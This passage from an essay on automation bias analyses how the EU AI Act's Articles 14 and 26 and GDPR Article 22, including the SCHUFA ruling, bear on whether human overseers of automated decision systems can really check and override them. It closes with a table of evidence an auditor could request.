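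Mitchell and colleagues suggest further warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that collecting these data is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows the company is timing them can leave a file open without reading it, but this won't help them catch a planted error.

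## What European law requires

EU law limits how freely organisations can choose among these measures. The AI Act sets rules for how companies design and use AI systems, including what overseers must be able to know and do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people using their personal data, and it can apply even when a person has formally approved the decision.

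### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the law, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively" while they are in use. These systems include software for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in medical devices. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do.

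| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Cause of deference it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions | Cognitive: a wrong model of the system |
| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | Cognitive: too much trust, or habit |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Cognitive: misreading the output |
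| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Structural: no alternative to accepting |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Structural: no way to halt it |

Point (b) is the only one that mentions automation bias, and a provider could meet it without giving anyone a new option. If the insurance company's software counted as high-risk, a warning about overreliance might satisfy point (b). The software would still fail point (d) if it carried out its own recommendations at midnight, whatever the reviewer had pressed.

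Points (a) and (c) also require more than awareness of automation bias. A reviewer may know that people overtrust software without knowing that this program never checks for forged invoices. The difference matters because general warnings have a poor record of reducing the bias.

Point (d) concerns a single output, while point (e) concerns the whole system. A reviewer who discovers that the software misreads every travel claim needs to stop it, because overriding its outputs one at a time could take days. The system must also stop in a "safe state". For an insurer, that might mean undecided claims wait in a queue instead of going through automatically.

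Point (d) clearly applies if an overseer cannot reject the output, but less clearly if rejecting it is possible but difficult or discouraged. Article 14 doesn't mention workloads, override forms or managers who dislike disagreement. A claimant's lawyer could argue that oversight under those conditions is not "effective". The provider's lawyer could reply that paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that the provider does not set the workload.

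One rule in Article 14 directly changes the overseer's job. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, its user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs, who shared a task, made about as many errors as individuals. But if EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum, which are probably among the main uses of such systems.

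### When the duties apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The same dates apply to the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

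A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private employer could therefore install hiring software in 2029 that its provider never had to design for effective oversight.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules on AI literacy, meaning what staff know about AI, have applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough, but since the 2026 amendment they only have to take measures that support learning, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For now, the Act gives an insurer a reason to offer its reviewers a course, but not to give them a working override.

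### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides duties in a way that does not match the causes of automation bias. Only providers have an explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias, but it occurs in the deployer's workplace. Researchers attribute it partly to the interface, which the provider controls, and partly to tiredness, training, accountability, workload and the social environment, most of which the deployer can influence.

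Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as a requirement to display a notice. They would instead interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. They also point out that the focus on one bias could encourage providers to design systems that make overseers too suspicious. If the insurance software expressed doubt about everything, for example, reviewers might reject more of the 54 correct recommendations. Those mistakes would harm the insurer and its customers, while the provider could cite its caution in its defence.

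Some systems may never come under Article 14. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system that only supports their decision, so the presence of a reviewer is weak evidence of low risk. The provider must document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it, but nobody has to approve it beforehand.

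The best argument for dividing duties between providers and deployers is that each is responsible for what it controls. A provider that sells hiring software to 500 employers cannot know how many applications each recruiter handles or how each manager treats disagreement, but the employers do. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if it poses a risk.

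Article 14 lets providers specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. The insurance software's provider could write in those instructions that a proper check takes 15 minutes and that nobody should check more than 24 claims a day. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but for the purpose of carrying out the provider's measures. An insurer that gave one reviewer 60 claims a day would then find it hard to defend its staffing.

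Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must enable awareness of automation bias to the extent that they control its causes. So the mismatch they describe is partly about which duties the Act states explicitly.

The defence is weaker if providers don't write such instructions, and they have a commercial reason not to. Software advertised as allowing 60 decisions a day will probably outsell a rival whose manual sets a limit of 24. Without an instruction about time, a complaint about workload would depend on the words "necessary support", which courts have not interpreted because the duty does not yet apply. "Authority" is also ambiguous, since it could mean formal authority, which the Polish job advisers had, or real authority, which they largely lacked.

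### Proving a lack of awareness

Even if it is clear who must enable awareness of automation bias, someone has to prove that they failed to do so. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this duty to be unusually hard to enforce, although courts regularly rule on other states of mind, such as intent and knowledge. A court case may concern a single decision, which can rarely show that someone was biased. Repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, and there is no accepted standard test for automation bias.

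It may also be unclear what an unbiased overseer would have decided. In one of their examples, a provider of hiring software counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the difference is one person. An overseer who approves the list may have been careless, or may have examined it and reasonably found it fair. The provider's threshold would not settle the matter, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

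Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that a provider or deployer failed to enable awareness of it. This seems too strong. Lyell's students and the pilots with the false fire message knew about the danger and were still biased, so bias alone does not show that someone was unaware.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from expert witnesses who review records of what the overseers did and what information they had received. They also want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI. The strictest approach would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators would impose that expense on every high-risk system.

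Points (d) and (e) should be easier to enforce because an inspector can press the override button and check whether it works, without establishing what anyone was thinking.

### Authority that exists only on paper

An override button may work when an inspector tests it and still be of little use to the person overseeing the system. The EDPS paper on human oversight lists several mistaken assumptions that bear on what "authority" and "override" should mean, though it does not interpret the law.

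Operators do not always have the authority to decide, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Even those with formal authority may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to question it. The EDPS's example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so making its members more aware of automation bias would not have helped.

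Operators also cannot be assumed to have suitable means of overriding the system. A screen may display information too late or too unclearly for anyone to notice an error, and the controls may be slow or confusing. In the Polish job centres, the way the software presented its results made their accuracy hard for advisers to judge. Even advisers whose managers allowed overrides would therefore have had little basis for making one.

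The EDPS also describes Robodebt, an Australian system that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, and in theory they had the power and understanding to override them. Many processed the notices without properly reviewing them because management set volume targets. The EDPS presents this as a failure of the operators' intentions, but a structural explanation seems at least as good, since anyone in those jobs would have had the same targets.

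An experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals supports the EDPS's concern about intentions. Some participants received AI recommendations, and they were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer with plenty of time and a working override may therefore still use the override only when it benefits the employer.

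The EDPS proposes that organisations presume a process is automated where operators rely heavily on recommendations, even if a person makes the final decision. European data protection law already contains a similar idea.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Laux and Ruschemeier list three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person consents. If "solely" meant that no human was involved, a company could avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign whatever the software produced.

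In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and lenders used them to decide on loans. The court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the score was decisive for the final outcome, even if the person responsible had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

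The test therefore depends on what influenced the decision, regardless of who signed it. The lender has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but that does not settle the question, because the score may determine which decision the lender makes.

It also doesn't matter under Article 22 why the lender follows the score. A loan officer might trust it too much, have no time to read the application, or fear a reprimand for disagreeing, and in each case the score could be decisive. An applicant can therefore rely on Article 22 without proving that anyone had automation bias. For the same reason, a finding that a lender broke the rule would not show which remedy the lender needs.

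Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make a decision that counts as automated under the GDPR. In a 2021 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful that qualified human oversight could secure people's rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. The two views are compatible if oversight counts as qualified only when it really influences decisions.

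It is harder to determine how much influence makes a score decisive. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but questions whether the officers were judging independently. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they were.

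Accuracy might not be a defence under Article 22 either. A loan officer who read every application and concluded that the score was the best available evidence would still be drawing strongly on it. It is debatable whether the law should treat this officer like one who never read the applications, since only the first gave applicants any human consideration.

In the insurance example, a customer whose refused claim was among the 36 that the reviewer has no time to check could argue strongly that the software made the decision, although the insurer might claim that automation was necessary for the contract. The rule could also change, because proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published its note on the July 2026 amendments, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

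### What an auditor could request

The articles do not specify exactly which records would show that oversight works. An auditor who wanted to check compliance and also find out why overseers defer to the system could request the following.

| Rule | Evidence | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | The instructions for use, and a test in which overseers interpret sample outputs and predict which errors the system makes | The cognitive explanation: whether they misunderstand the system |
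| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Training materials, overseers' estimates of the error rate, and the share of planted errors they follow | The cognitive explanation: whether they overtrust the system, and whether awareness changes what they do |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | A trial override traced to its final effect, and records of overrides that somebody later reversed | The structural explanation: whether they have a real alternative |
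| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A supervised stop, with the time it takes and what happens to unfinished cases | The structural explanation: whether they can halt the system safely |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Staff schedules, the time a proper check takes, and appraisals of people who override the system | The structural explanation: whether they have the time to check and can afford to disagree |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outcomes when the score conflicts with the file, and a test that changes only the score | Neither explanation: how strongly the score influences decisions |

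Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions, but time stamps are ambiguous on their own. If the insurance reviewer approved most claims after six minutes, the reviewer took the average time the company allows. The time stamps would support the cognitive explanation only if the reviewer had time to spare, so the auditor also needs the staff schedule.

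The EDPS recommends that external audits also cover whether overseers should judge a case before they see the system's answer, and whether the organisation's culture encourages them to challenge that answer. Much of the evidence on culture will be in the deployer's personnel records, which the provider never sees. An auditor who examined only the provider could confirm that the instructions are clear, the warning is suitable and the override button works, but could not tell whether managers punish people for pressing it.
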